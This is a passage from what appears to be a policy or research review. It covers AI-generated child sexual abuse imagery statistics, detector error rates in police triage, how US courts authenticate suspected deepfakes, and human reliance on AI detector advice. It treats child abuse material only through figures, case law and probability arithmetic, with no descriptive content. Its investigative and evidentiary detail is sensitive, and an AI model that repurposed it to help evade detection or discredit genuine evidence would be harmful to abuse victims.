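In the last row the danger comes from believing the wrong story. Somebody caught with a genuine photograph has a reason to claim that AI made it, because police who accept the claim may stop looking for the child. None of the hotline figures counts how often this happens. (Proving in a prosecution that the child is real is a further task, with its own standard of proof.)

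These cases are becoming harder to tell apart by eye. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that IWF analysts used to mention an overly polished look when asked how they recognised AI images. In 2025 they found that they could no longer rely on this, because many synthetic images now look as ordinary and imperfect as the photographs they see every day.

### What the official figures count

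The IWF recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025 and identified 4,586 of them, or 1%, as AI-generated. In the first half of 2026, it assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). That is 38% more than the IWF's total for all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives a 2025 total of 4,512, which would make the rise 40%.

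These counts fluctuate more than the headlines suggest. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to 4,586 before rising again. The figures cover what analysts found and assessed, which may depend on where they look as well as on how much material exists.

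The 1% figure also depends on how well analysts recognise synthetic images. UK law treats an AI image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one, so the IWF is counting images that are, by definition, hard to recognise. If its analysts recognised only half of the synthetic images and never mistook a photograph for one, the true share would be 2%. If they instead mislabelled one photograph in 200, about half of the 4,586 images they counted as AI would be real photographs. The IWF has not published error rates that would show which scenario is closer to the truth.

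A separate UK count comes from Report Remove, a service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down. It received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed the image was fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The total includes ordinary image editing, and nobody has to show that AI was involved, but each report comes from a real child.

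NCMEC's most quoted figure is far larger and much harder to interpret. It received 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Its own breakdown, in rounded minimum figures, looks like this:

| What the reports concern | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Possible abuse material that Amazon found while scanning AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies said they had found in training data | 12,000 |
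| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it | 30,000 |
| Users "engaging" with an existing abuse file through AI, or altering one | 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved in some way that the report doesn't make clear | 133,000 |

Amazon checks public web data for known abuse material before it trains its models. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) explains that it reported 1,098,047 possible finds in 2025. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them as abuse material, and the company retracted the other 99.6%. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that none of the reports concerned AI-generated images and that Amazon deliberately flags too much so as not to miss anything.

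The episode shows the effect of a low base rate. Amazon scanned billions of items, and fewer than one in 1,800 was a false match. But abuse material was so rare among those items that 249 out of every 250 matches were wrong.

For months the public had no way of knowing this. NCMEC's reporting form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for different reasons. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how journalists and senators took 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025 as a flood of AI-made imagery, although 380,000 of them came from Amazon. NCMEC replied that Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash, and that it had only just learned about the false matches.

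Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain, roughly six times the total for 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out that these are tips rather than separate images or victims, and that many don't establish how AI was involved. NCMEC also gives a narrower total of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That number is the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows of the table, so four fifths of it comes from the loosely worded category about existing files. The number of reports of AI-made abuse imagery in 2025 is therefore 7,000, 182,000 or 1.5 million, depending on the definition.

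The number of files is a better measure of investigators' workload than the number of reports. NCMEC staff classed 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, so synthetic files made up at most about 1% of those it labelled, similar to the IWF's share. Europol and Interpol don't appear to publish a comparable count.

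### What investigators say about lost time

In the ABC News article, law enforcement officials said they worried about wasting time and resources tracking down children who don't exist. NCMEC calls the labelling of AI content critical to how police sort and investigate reports. These concerns come from people who know the work, but no police force appears to have published an estimate of the hours lost.

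Even if synthetic images make up only 1% of files, they could take up much more than 1% of investigators' time. Software deals with a known file almost instantly, but investigators could spend days trying to identify a synthetic child, because failing to find a match doesn't show that the child isn't real. A few such searches might take longer than processing thousands of routine files.

Poor reports also waste time, and an image detector would not help with those. If NCMEC cannot work out where the offence took place in 10% of company reports, that is over two million reports a year. The UK's National Crime Agency says that police there arrest nearly 1,000 offenders and safeguard more than 1,200 children every month over online sexual abuse of all kinds, so investigating an image of a child who does not exist takes time away from work that regularly finds real children.

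### A queue of 10,000 files

Suppose a police unit has 10,000 new files, 500 of them photographs of real children and 9,500 synthetic. A mix like this might come from a suspect who generates pictures in bulk, and the IWF has seen large sets that all depict the same child. A detector that catches 95% of synthetic files and wrongly flags 2% of real ones would set aside 9,025 synthetic files and 10 real ones. Of the 965 files that remain, 490 are real, so the share of real photographs rises from one in 20 to about one in two.

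Whether that is a good result depends on what the unit does with the 9,035 files in the other pile. If it deletes or closes them, it avoids examining about 900 synthetic files for each real photograph it loses. At five minutes a file, that saves 75 hours, or about two weeks of one officer's time. Few people would knowingly give up a photograph that might lead to an abused child to save that much time.

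The detector looks much better if the unit puts those files at the back of the queue. If officers have time for only 1,000 files this month, they would reach about 50 of the real photographs in random order and 490 with the detector's help. They would still review the other ten, but later.

The same detector would do more harm than good on a different mix of real and AI images. The table applies the detector's error rates to three queues of 10,000 files. The last queue has the share of AI images that the IWF recorded in 2025.

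| Real photographs in the queue | Synthetic files set aside | Real photographs set aside | Real share of the set-aside pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9,025 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 99% | 95 | 198 | 68% |

In the last queue, most of the images the detector removes are evidence of real abuse, and officers save less than 1% of their work. By Bayes' rule, a unit would therefore have to know roughly its mix of real and synthetic images before using a detector, even just to decide which images to review first.

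The 95% and 2% rates are also generous. Yu and colleagues' ten conventional detectors caught an average of 27.6% of fakes that had circulated as news and wrongly flagged an average of 11.6% of real photographs. Applied to the first queue, those rates would set aside 2,622 synthetic files and 58 real photographs, and only 6% of the remaining files would be real. The news pictures were very different from abuse imagery, so the comparison doesn't predict how a detector would perform on it, but it does show how much the result depends on the error rates.

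Altered photographs add a problem that a more accurate detector can't fix. If one in 20 of the 9,500 synthetic files is an altered picture of a real child, the detector correctly sets aside as synthetic about 451 files with a real victim, compared with 10 that it sets aside by mistake.

### Presuming a real child

Because dismissing a real child's image as synthetic is much worse than investigating a synthetic one, a sensible rule is to presume that a file shows a real child until evidence other than its appearance shows otherwise. Under this rule, officers may use a detector to decide which files to examine first, but not to rule any out. If an image is judged synthetic, officers would still check whether it was made from a photograph of a real person, looking for a match among known victims, the suspect's own photographs and the children around the suspect.

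Evidence from the generator would be stronger than a detector's estimate. Amazon's image models add a watermark, a hidden signal that a corresponding tool can recognise, and by default attach a provenance record, signed information about how a file was made. Amazon notes that such information can help police distinguish generated content from images of child victims. But most files will lack these marks whether or not they are photographs, and a mark on an altered picture doesn't show that the child in it is invented.

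Spot checks of the set-aside pile are worth doing, but they can easily miss real photographs. If 10 of the 9,035 files were real, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them more than half of the time. The unit would need to open about 2,340 files, a quarter of the pile, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Presuming that the child in an image is real takes time away from real victims when the child turns out to be invented. That is a fair reason for using a detector to decide which files to examine first when a unit can't examine them all. It is a weaker reason to close files, because an unopened file at the back of the queue takes up hardly any time.

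### The detector the US government tried

ICE (2025), the US immigration and customs agency, published a justification for buying a three-month trial licence from Hive, an AI detection company, without competing bids. The licence was for the Cyber Crimes Center of ICE's investigative branch and would cost at most $250,000. ICE argued that only Hive could detect the relevant content with the precision it needed. In September 2025 the same branch also got facial recognition software to identify victims and offenders in child exploitation cases and people who assault officers, with an initial commitment of $3.75 million.

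Part of the evidence for choosing Hive was a University of Chicago study of art. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) collected 280 works by human artists, 40 in each of seven styles such as anime, watercolour and photography. They made 350 matching images with five generators, then tested five detection programs and three groups of people. Hive did better than all the others and never labelled a human work as AI-generated. Photographs enlarged with AI caused no significant problems, which is encouraging because an enlarged photograph of a child still shows a real child.

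The study is reasonable evidence that Hive was the best of those five programs in 2024 and that it rarely misclassified human art as AI-generated. It provides little evidence about abuse casework, because Ha and colleagues state in a footnote that they were not trying to tell deepfakes from real photographs, and that they included photographs as art, not as records of real events.

The perfect record on human works also doesn't rule out false alarms. No errors on 280 works is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.1%, which would mean five false alarms among the 500 real photographs in the queue above. Only 40 of the works were photographs, and on those alone the true rate could be as high as 7%, or 36 of the 500. The photographs were also by artists who had agreed to take part, so they may have little in common with a grainy snapshot that has passed through several phones and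 websites.

Other findings point to weaknesses that would matter to police. Deliberate alterations made Hive less accurate, and people who trade in illegal images have reason to hide where the images came from. All of the commercial and research programs did worst on images from Firefly, then the newest major generator. Hive may well have retrained its software since, in which case the 2024 scores no longer apply to the product that ICE bought.

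### No published accuracy on real casework

Neither ICE nor Hive appears to have published results from the trial, and no agency or company seems to have published a detector's hit rate and false alarm rate on actual abuse files. Outside researchers can't easily measure these rates themselves, because possessing the material is a crime.

The agencies could measure how often a detector wrongly labels photographs of real children as synthetic, which is the more important of the two rates. They already hold many files that they know to be photographs, either because police have identified the child or because the file was in circulation before image generators existed. They could run the detector on 1,000 of these without anyone having to look at them again. A detector with a true rate of 2% would flag about 20, enough to distinguish it from one with a rate of 0.5% or 10%. Older files may differ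 from those that recent phones produce, which could bias the result in either direction, so the set would also need recent photographs of identified victims.

Measuring the hit rate is harder because it requires files known to be synthetic, such as those police have traced to a generator on a suspect's computer. The test should score altered photographs of real children separately from images of invented children.

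## Authenticating images in court

Before an American jury sees a photograph, the party offering it must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. The judge need not be convinced, and the other side can still tell the jury that the picture is fake. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes the Rule 901 standard as low in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). States have their own rules, many of them modelled on the federal ones.

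### Knowing the scene and judging the picture

Usually a witness who knows the scene testifies that the photograph shows it accurately. The witness need not have taken the picture. If a security camera recorded something that nobody saw, the party offering the footage can instead explain how the camera system works and who kept the files.

The experiments on synthetic images are relevant to only part of authentication. A tenant who was in the kitchen when the ceiling fell can testify that it fell and that the photograph matches what they saw. That testimony depends on the tenant's memory and honesty, which the experiments don't measure. They measure how well people can tell whether an image is real by looking at it, as a juror might, and untrained people do this badly.

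Many witnesses fall between these cases. A woman who recognises her brother in a picture of an event she didn't attend knows his face, but not whether the event happened. The closest test is Kramer and colleagues' celebrity experiment, in which the people who knew a face best accepted 79% of genuine photographs and 71% of synthetic ones as real. Their acceptance therefore raised the odds that a picture was genuine by a factor of only 1.1. A sister may notice other signs of a fake, such as a jacket her brother doesn't own, but recognising his face is very weak evidence that the picture is genuine.

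### A fake that the judge caught

In Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted videos of a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski found in 2025 that two of them were AI-made. The person in the videos spoke in a monotone, paused in the wrong places and moved their lips out of time with the words. Kolakowski also found that somebody had inserted a man into a still from a doorbell camera, in which the man was in colour and the background was in black and white. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reprinted her reasoning in the papers for its May meeting.

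Kolakowski relied on more than the exhibits' appearance. The case file contained a genuine video of the same witness, in which the accent and gestures were quite different. The metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file, showed that an iPhone 6 had recorded one of the videos, but the plaintiffs' account required features introduced with the iPhone 15. She dismissed the whole case as a sanction.

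The fakes were also poor. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's papers, called this "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski was suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. The case shows that a judge can catch a clumsy fake by using a reference recording and metadata, but it does not show how many better fakes go undetected.

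### Genuine footage called fake

In DeMissie v. Ford, a federal case in Nevada, a man sued a casino after a confrontation with its security guards. He claimed that somebody had used deepfake technology to falsify what he said in both the police body-camera video and the casino's surveillance footage. His main evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video, which he said could not occur naturally.

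A police systems administrator declared that the department has no way to add sound or pictures to its recordings. The casino's side submitted a forensic analyst's report stating that its files were authentic. The judge watched the footage privately, found no evidence of alteration and rejected the claim in 2026. The plaintiff had offered nothing to rebut the two statements.

He asked the court to penalise the other side for tampering with evidence, so he had to show that tampering was more likely than not. A party who only wants to keep a video from the jury has no such burden under Rule 901. Although his claim was unsupported, the other side had to produce two sworn or expert statements, and the judge had to spend time on it.

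Other courts have disagreed about what effect such a claim should have. In State v. Amyda, an Iowa man on trial for sexual abuse said that a video of the act might be a deepfake. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to admit the video, because the man had pointed to no evidence that it was fake and it showed no signs of fabrication. The first reason is sound, but the second depends on judges being able to spot a good fake by eye.

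In February 2026, New York's highest court held by four votes to three in Matter of M.S. that a party had not properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. Someone with technical skills had held the videos, and the majority gave little weight to the furniture matching the real room, because forgers often start from real pictures. In dissent, Judge Singas objected that anyone could now demand expert testimony just by saying "deepfake".

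The majority was right to give little weight to the matching furniture. Kramer and colleagues, among others, made their test images by uploading a real photograph and asking an image generator for a similar one, and a forger could do the same with a picture of a bedroom. But often only the abuser and the child are present during abuse, so a court that gives matching details little weight may exclude genuine recordings that nobody else can vouch for.

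### Does crying fake work?

Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals from text or video. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another tried to rally supporters against the politician's opponents.

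Both versions raised support for the politician among people of different parties more than silence or an apology did. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They did not lower people's general trust in the media.

The video result is somewhat reassuring for courts, but the experiments did not test still photographs and predate today's video generators. People who know that an app can make a convincing video from a typed sentence may come to treat video as these participants treated text. Supporting a politician is also different from reaching a verdict. Jurors hear the other side's reply, which should weaken a false claim, but a criminal defendant needs only to raise a reasonable doubt.

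Judges can already limit unsupported suggestions that evidence is fake. In United States v. Peterson (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In Lee v. City of Troy (2021), a federal judge set aside a verdict after defence lawyers had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

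### The "virtual child" defence

Child abuse prosecutions raised the same problem two decades earlier. A 1996 law had banned sexual images that only appeared to show a child, including computer-made ones. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck it down because it covered images that were neither obscene nor made by abusing a real child. The government had warned that defendants would claim their pictures were computer-made and that experts might be unable to prove otherwise. In 2003, Congress passed a narrower law that includes an offence for obscene images, whether or not they show a real child.

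Defendants went on to argue that prosecutors must prove the child was real, and must call an expert to do so. Appeals courts generally agreed that it was up to the jury to decide whether the child was real, but did not require an expert. In United States v. Kimler (2003), the court reasoned that juries could still distinguish real images from virtual ones. In the more recent Schram decision, the court instead reasoned that the government need not disprove a speculative claim that a child is virtual.

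Holmes, Banks and Farid tested Kimler's assumption in *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits* (2016). They showed 250 people 60 portraits, some photographs and some computer graphics from before AI image generators. Viewers correctly identified 92% of the photographs but only 60% of the graphics. Another group, which had brief training first, identified 85% of the photographs and 76% of the graphics.

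The training mostly made people more willing to answer "computer-generated". Their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, barely rose, from 1.66 to 1.74, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.58 to 0.17. The researchers nevertheless concluded that a little training greatly improves accuracy.

In a prosecution, the important judgment is that an image is a photograph. Untrained viewers judged 92% of photographs and 40% of computer-generated portraits to be photographs, so that judgment multiplied the odds that a picture was a photograph by 2.3. A juror who started at even odds would then be about 70% sure, well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. For Tan and colleagues' lay participants, who judged newer AI images of objects rather than faces, the factor would be only about 1.9.

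Prosecutors often have better evidence that a child is real than someone's visual judgment of the image. A police officer may have met the child, or the file may match one that NCMEC recorded before AI image generators existed. Such evidence is hardest to find for new images of unidentified children.

### What the rule-makers propose

The federal committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes. It has two steps:

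1. The party challenging an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part.
2. If the challenger does that, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The challenger would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court ordered otherwise. According to the rule's draft note, a witness's knowledge would not usually be enough at the second step, because a good fake can deceive a knowledgeable witness.

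In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) lists eight facts that Capra suggested in September as possible grounds for challenging an item of evidence. They include odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the item, and independent evidence that contradicts it. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item itself.

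Proposed Rule 707 instead addresses evidence that a party openly presents as AI output, such as a facial recognition match offered by someone who only ran the software. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the published version, which would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the reliability standards for expert testimony. Baker Botts, a law firm, counts more than 70 written comments on that version. The committee then redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases.

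Neither proposal is close to taking effect. The committee decided in 2025 to keep Rule 901(c) in reserve, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In May 2026 it again held the rule back because courts had seen few deepfake disputes, and it sent both proposals to its autumn meeting for expert advice. At that meeting, in Boston on 15 October, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future, according to Brinsa. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

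Capra had calculated that if Rule 901(c) was approved for public comment in spring 2026, it could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest. On the same schedule, approval in spring 2027 would move the earliest date to December 2029.

Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 instead requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer who knew or should have known that an item was false or artificially manipulated, and offered it without disclosing this, risks contempt of court and professional discipline. The law doesn't change the standard for admitting evidence, and it does little about people who represent themselves.

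Ontario, Canada, is working on civil procedure rules for AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text of the rules was due in November. Ontario's Evidence Act already requires anyone offering an electronic record to produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that the record is what they claim, which is practically the same low bar as Rule 901.

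### What a verdict adds to other proof

A verdict from a viewer or a detector should shift a court's belief according to its likelihood ratio. The table gives the chance that a picture is synthetic after each verdict, starting from three levels of suspicion based on the other evidence in a case. The lay and Gemini 3 Flash figures come from Tan and colleagues' evidence photographs, and the conventional detector figures come from Yu and colleagues' news images. The Gemini figures use the highest plausible false alarm rate, 1.5%.

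| Verdict | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay person says "synthetic" | 2% | 17% | 55% |
| Average conventional detector says "synthetic" | 2% | 21% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash says "synthetic" | at least 28% | at least 81% | at least 96% |
| Lay person says "real" | 0.5% | 6% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash says "real" | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

Without other grounds for suspicion, the verdict of a layperson or an average detector shouldn't be enough for a challenge under Rule 901(c), so the draft's first step is well founded. The right-hand column is more worrying because a weak verdict can push a closely balanced dispute past 50%, the threshold that decides the second step. A judge who finds the evidence on both sides about equal should be wary of letting an image's appearance settle the matter.

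Gemini's "synthetic" verdict is strong evidence, but its "real" verdict is much weaker evidence than the table suggests when the image may come from one of the best generators. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested detected only 5.9% of images from Gemini 3 Pro Image. If that is the suspected generator, a "real" verdict would lower a 40% probability that the image is synthetic to about 39%. A party should not be able to prove a photograph genuine by showing that a detector classified it as real.

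The redrafted Rule 707 would help judges screen detector scores that a party offers to the jury without an expert. Under its draft note, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. A score from a program tested only on faces would carry little weight in a dispute about a receipt. Federal judges aren't bound by most evidence rules when they decide whether to admit evidence, so they could still consider the score at that stage.

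### Judges as gatekeepers

Capra argues that judges will be better than jurors at recognising deepfakes, especially because they see evidence repeatedly. A new study by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier gives reason to doubt this. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) carries the abstract. In the study, 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. They did no better than guessing on images and audio, and worse than guessing on video and text. Legal training gave no advantage, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

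Experience usually improves a skill only when people find out whether they were right. Judges seldom learn later that an exhibit was fake. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study got no feedback and did not improve during their session.

Unlike jurors, judges can also order a party to hand over the original file, hear witnesses while the jury is out of the room and take expert advice before they decide. The higher standard in Rule 901(c) could therefore be useful if judges base their decisions on a file's history. If they relied on appearance and performed like the lay participants in Tan and colleagues' study, they would exclude 36% of genuine photographs and about half of genuine receipts, and admit 35% of synthetic photographs.

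The draft note's doubts about witnesses with knowledge also go too far when the witness saw the event. They make sense for a witness who recognises a face or a voice. In Burnley v. Valentin (2026), a federal court in Virginia accepted a disputed recording of a phone call because a witness knew the defendant's voice, but Ivory and colleagues' participants were right about cloned voices only 54% of the time. A witness who saw the event can confirm the main thing that the picture shows, even if they might miss a small alteration. A judge who discounted both kinds of witness equally would exclude real exhibits unnecessarily.

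### Who should pay for experts

Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert whose article appears in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' papers, argues that examining the phone or camera is the most reliable way to authenticate an image. A genuine photograph is normally stored with others taken around the same time, with consistent file names and system records. Someone can still photograph a synthetic image on a screen, but an examiner can often find traces of that.

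The owner of the phone can supply this evidence far more easily than the opponent, but the first step of draft Rule 901(c) requires the opponent to present evidence first. Several of the facts on Capra's list are hard to discover without the original file. In United States v. Martinez (2026), the defendant said that wiretap recordings were fabricated and asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. The judge refused and told him to argue the point to the jury. Under the draft rule, a defendant in his position might fail the first step because he had no access to the evidence he needed.

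A fairer arrangement would require the party offering a disputed picture to hand over the original file, and to let an examiner see the device where there is a specific reason for doubt. The challenger would pay for an expert to examine the picture, and would recover the cost if it turned out to be fake. The first step in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's proposal is easier to meet than the committee's, because a challenger would need only a specific, articulable reason for suspicion, which someone without an expert could often supply.

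Many people can't afford a forensic expert. Federal courts can pay for experts for poor criminal defendants, and in civil cases a judge can appoint a neutral expert and divide the cost between the parties. That helps in a large lawsuit, but in a small one, such as a dispute over a damaged sofa, a forensic report may cost more than the amount at stake. In small cases, it is more realistic to ask for the original image file and other evidence of the damage.

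### The case for leaving the rules alone

The best argument against new rules is that courts have had few problems so far. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges, and 931 (45%) responded. Only 15 had faced a claim that a picture, video or recording was a deepfake. Ten of those 15 opposed changing the rules, while 55% of the judges who had never faced such a claim wanted a change.

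Fifteen judges are too few to settle the matter, and the survey counts only challenges, so it would miss any fake that nobody challenged. One judge described a case in which an informant's fabricated recordings had led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors dropped that case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in court only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction. Brinsa notes that nobody has established whether AI was involved.

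Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, argues that the existing rules already let courts deter and detect forgeries, including AI-made ones, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Two cases support him. In Mendones, a judge caught the fake and ended the case, and in Amyda, the court dismissed an unsupported claim without needing a new rule. Matter of M.S. is the main counterexample, but it is a New York case, and a federal rule would not bind that state's courts.

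Another law professor, Ed Cheng, expects jurors to adjust. He argues that as fakes become common, people will trust pictures less and rely on the person who presents them, as they do with other testimony. Courts have no special rule for eyewitness identification either, although psychologists have found it less reliable than people think.

Jurors may adjust too little to changes in how common fakes are. Even with feedback after every clip, viewers in Josephs and colleagues' study moved their cut-off for calling a clip fake less than halfway to the best position when fakes became rarer. Jurors who distrust all pictures will reject more fakes, but also more genuine photographs of injuries and crimes. Cheng's argument is strongest when a credible witness vouches for the picture, and weakest for security footage and for pictures whose only witness is a child, where the file's history may be the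 only other thing a court can check.

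## Oversight that relies on people judging model outputs

The judge in Mendones caught two fake videos with the help of a case file, a reference recording and metadata. Most people who check AI output have less evidence and far more items to get through. How well the image experiments apply to them depends on which of three jobs they do:

- deciding whether an item is AI-made, as content moderators and fact-checkers do
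- deciding whether to accept a tool's advice, such as a detector's verdict on a photograph
- rating a model's answers, either to train the model or to measure how good it is

### What carries over from images

The experiments apply most directly to moderators, who face the same question as the participants and also know to expect fakes. That may help their accuracy a good deal. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) lists accuracy on deepfake videos as 51% for people who weren't looking for fakes and 66% for people who were, although the two figures come from different studies. Moderators can also consider an item's caption and the account that posted it. But they may see the same viral item many times, and *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a study of crowd workers judging deepfakes with sound, warns that repeated exposure can bias judgments.

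People who score poorly at detecting synthetic images may still be able to supervise AI, because checking whether an output is correct is a different task from telling whether a model made it. A lawyer who can't tell whether a person or a model summarised a contract can still find a wrong date by reading the contract. An editor who correctly identifies a picture as synthetic still doesn't know whether the event it illustrates took place. Detecting synthetic images is unusually hard because viewers normally have nothing to check the picture against. Kramer and colleagues' participants did better with reference photographs, and a rater with the source document may be in an even better position.

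The findings most likely to apply to people who rate model outputs are those about human judgment rather than about images. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, they often make the same mistakes as each other, and their confidence may not indicate which of their judgments are wrong. Epping and colleagues found the effect of rarity in judgments of blood cells, so it would not be surprising to find it in people who look for rare errors in a model's code.

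### People who see a detector's verdict

Groh, Epstein and colleagues ran two online studies with 15,016 participants for *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022). In the second study, people rated how likely a video was to be a deepfake, saw the probability that a leading detection model gave, and could then change their rating. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. According to Josephs and colleagues, people changed their rating 24% of the time and switched between "real" and "fake" only 12% of the time.

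If those figures describe the same answers, about 9.5 of every 12 switches were to the right answer and 2.5 to the wrong one, since the net gain was 7 points. The people who did switch mostly chose well, but they switched too seldom. The model was right about 78% of the time on the 54 videos in this study, so someone who copied it every time would have done better than people who weighed its advice. (*Diverse Misinformation* gives the model's accuracy as 65%, which presumably comes from a different set of videos.)

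Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, tested whether AI advice helps people identify synthetic faces in still images. Each participant judged 18 faces alone and then 18 with help, and two thirds of the faces came from GANs. Without help, people got about 56% right. A detector's verdict raised this to 59%, or 61% if the detector was trained to attend to the parts of a face that people look at. Showing other participants a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the detector didn't improve accuracy, with or without the verdict, although people who saw both agreed with the detector more often than people who saw only the verdict.

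Those detectors were right only 50% to 60% of the time, so people had little to gain from them. Boyd and colleagues therefore simulated an AI detector whose labels were right 90% of the time. People who saw its labels scored 63%, and people who were also told its accuracy scored 65%.

With another invented AI, which was right only 10% of the time, people still scored 57%. Boyd and colleagues infer that people sense how good an AI is, because they agreed with the good one on 63% of faces and the bad one on 48%. Most of that gap would appear even if people ignored the labels. Someone who is right 56% of the time will agree with the good AI on about 55% of faces and the bad one on about 45%, because the good AI is usually right and the bad one is usually wrong.

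A more recent experiment has a similar problem. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge 80 of Nightingale and Farid's faces. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half of the predictions were wrong. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it when it was useful.

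However, someone who never looked at the cards would also agree with correct predictions more often than with wrong ones. The researchers' baseline for unaided viewers is 67% accuracy, which means agreeing with 26.8 of the 40 correct predictions and 13.2 of the 40 wrong ones. The cards therefore added 3.5 agreements when they were right and 4.1 when they were wrong. They shifted about one answer in ten toward their prediction in both cases, which is little sign of strategic reliance. People were 57% accurate on faces with wrong guidance, about ten points below the baseline.

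As Pearson and colleagues calculated it, their c of −0.28 means that people leaned towards following the guidance, whichever answer it gave. They report it as a leaning towards answering "real", but they counted a "hit" as a correct answer given with correct guidance, and a "false alarm" as a wrong answer given with wrong guidance.

| Experiment | Tool's accuracy | People alone | People with the tool's advice |
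| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groh and colleagues, videos | 78% | 66% | 73% |
| Boyd and colleagues, invented AI | 90% | about 56% | 63% to 65% |
| Pearson and colleagues, invented guidance | 50% | 67% | 66% |

People in all three experiments underused good advice or accepted some bad advice, and often did both. The source of the advice made no significant difference for Pearson and colleagues' participants, but those with more positive views of AI were worse at telling right advice from wrong when they thought it came from an AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports, and their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did.

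An organisation can't learn how much its staff depend on a tool by asking them. The participants who told Pearson and colleagues they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only 50 of the 80 faces.

Professionals can also rely too heavily on software. Pearson and colleagues cite research on fingerprint examiners who work from a computer-ranked list of candidates. The examiners wrongly accepted more candidates near the top and missed more true matches further down.

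### Warnings that are hard to ignore

One response to underused advice is to make it more persuasive. Josephs and colleagues compared written warnings that a video was fake with visual ones, in which software exaggerated the video's flaws until the face rippled and warped. Each of 298 people rated 60 videos, received one kind of warning or the other, and could then revise their ratings.

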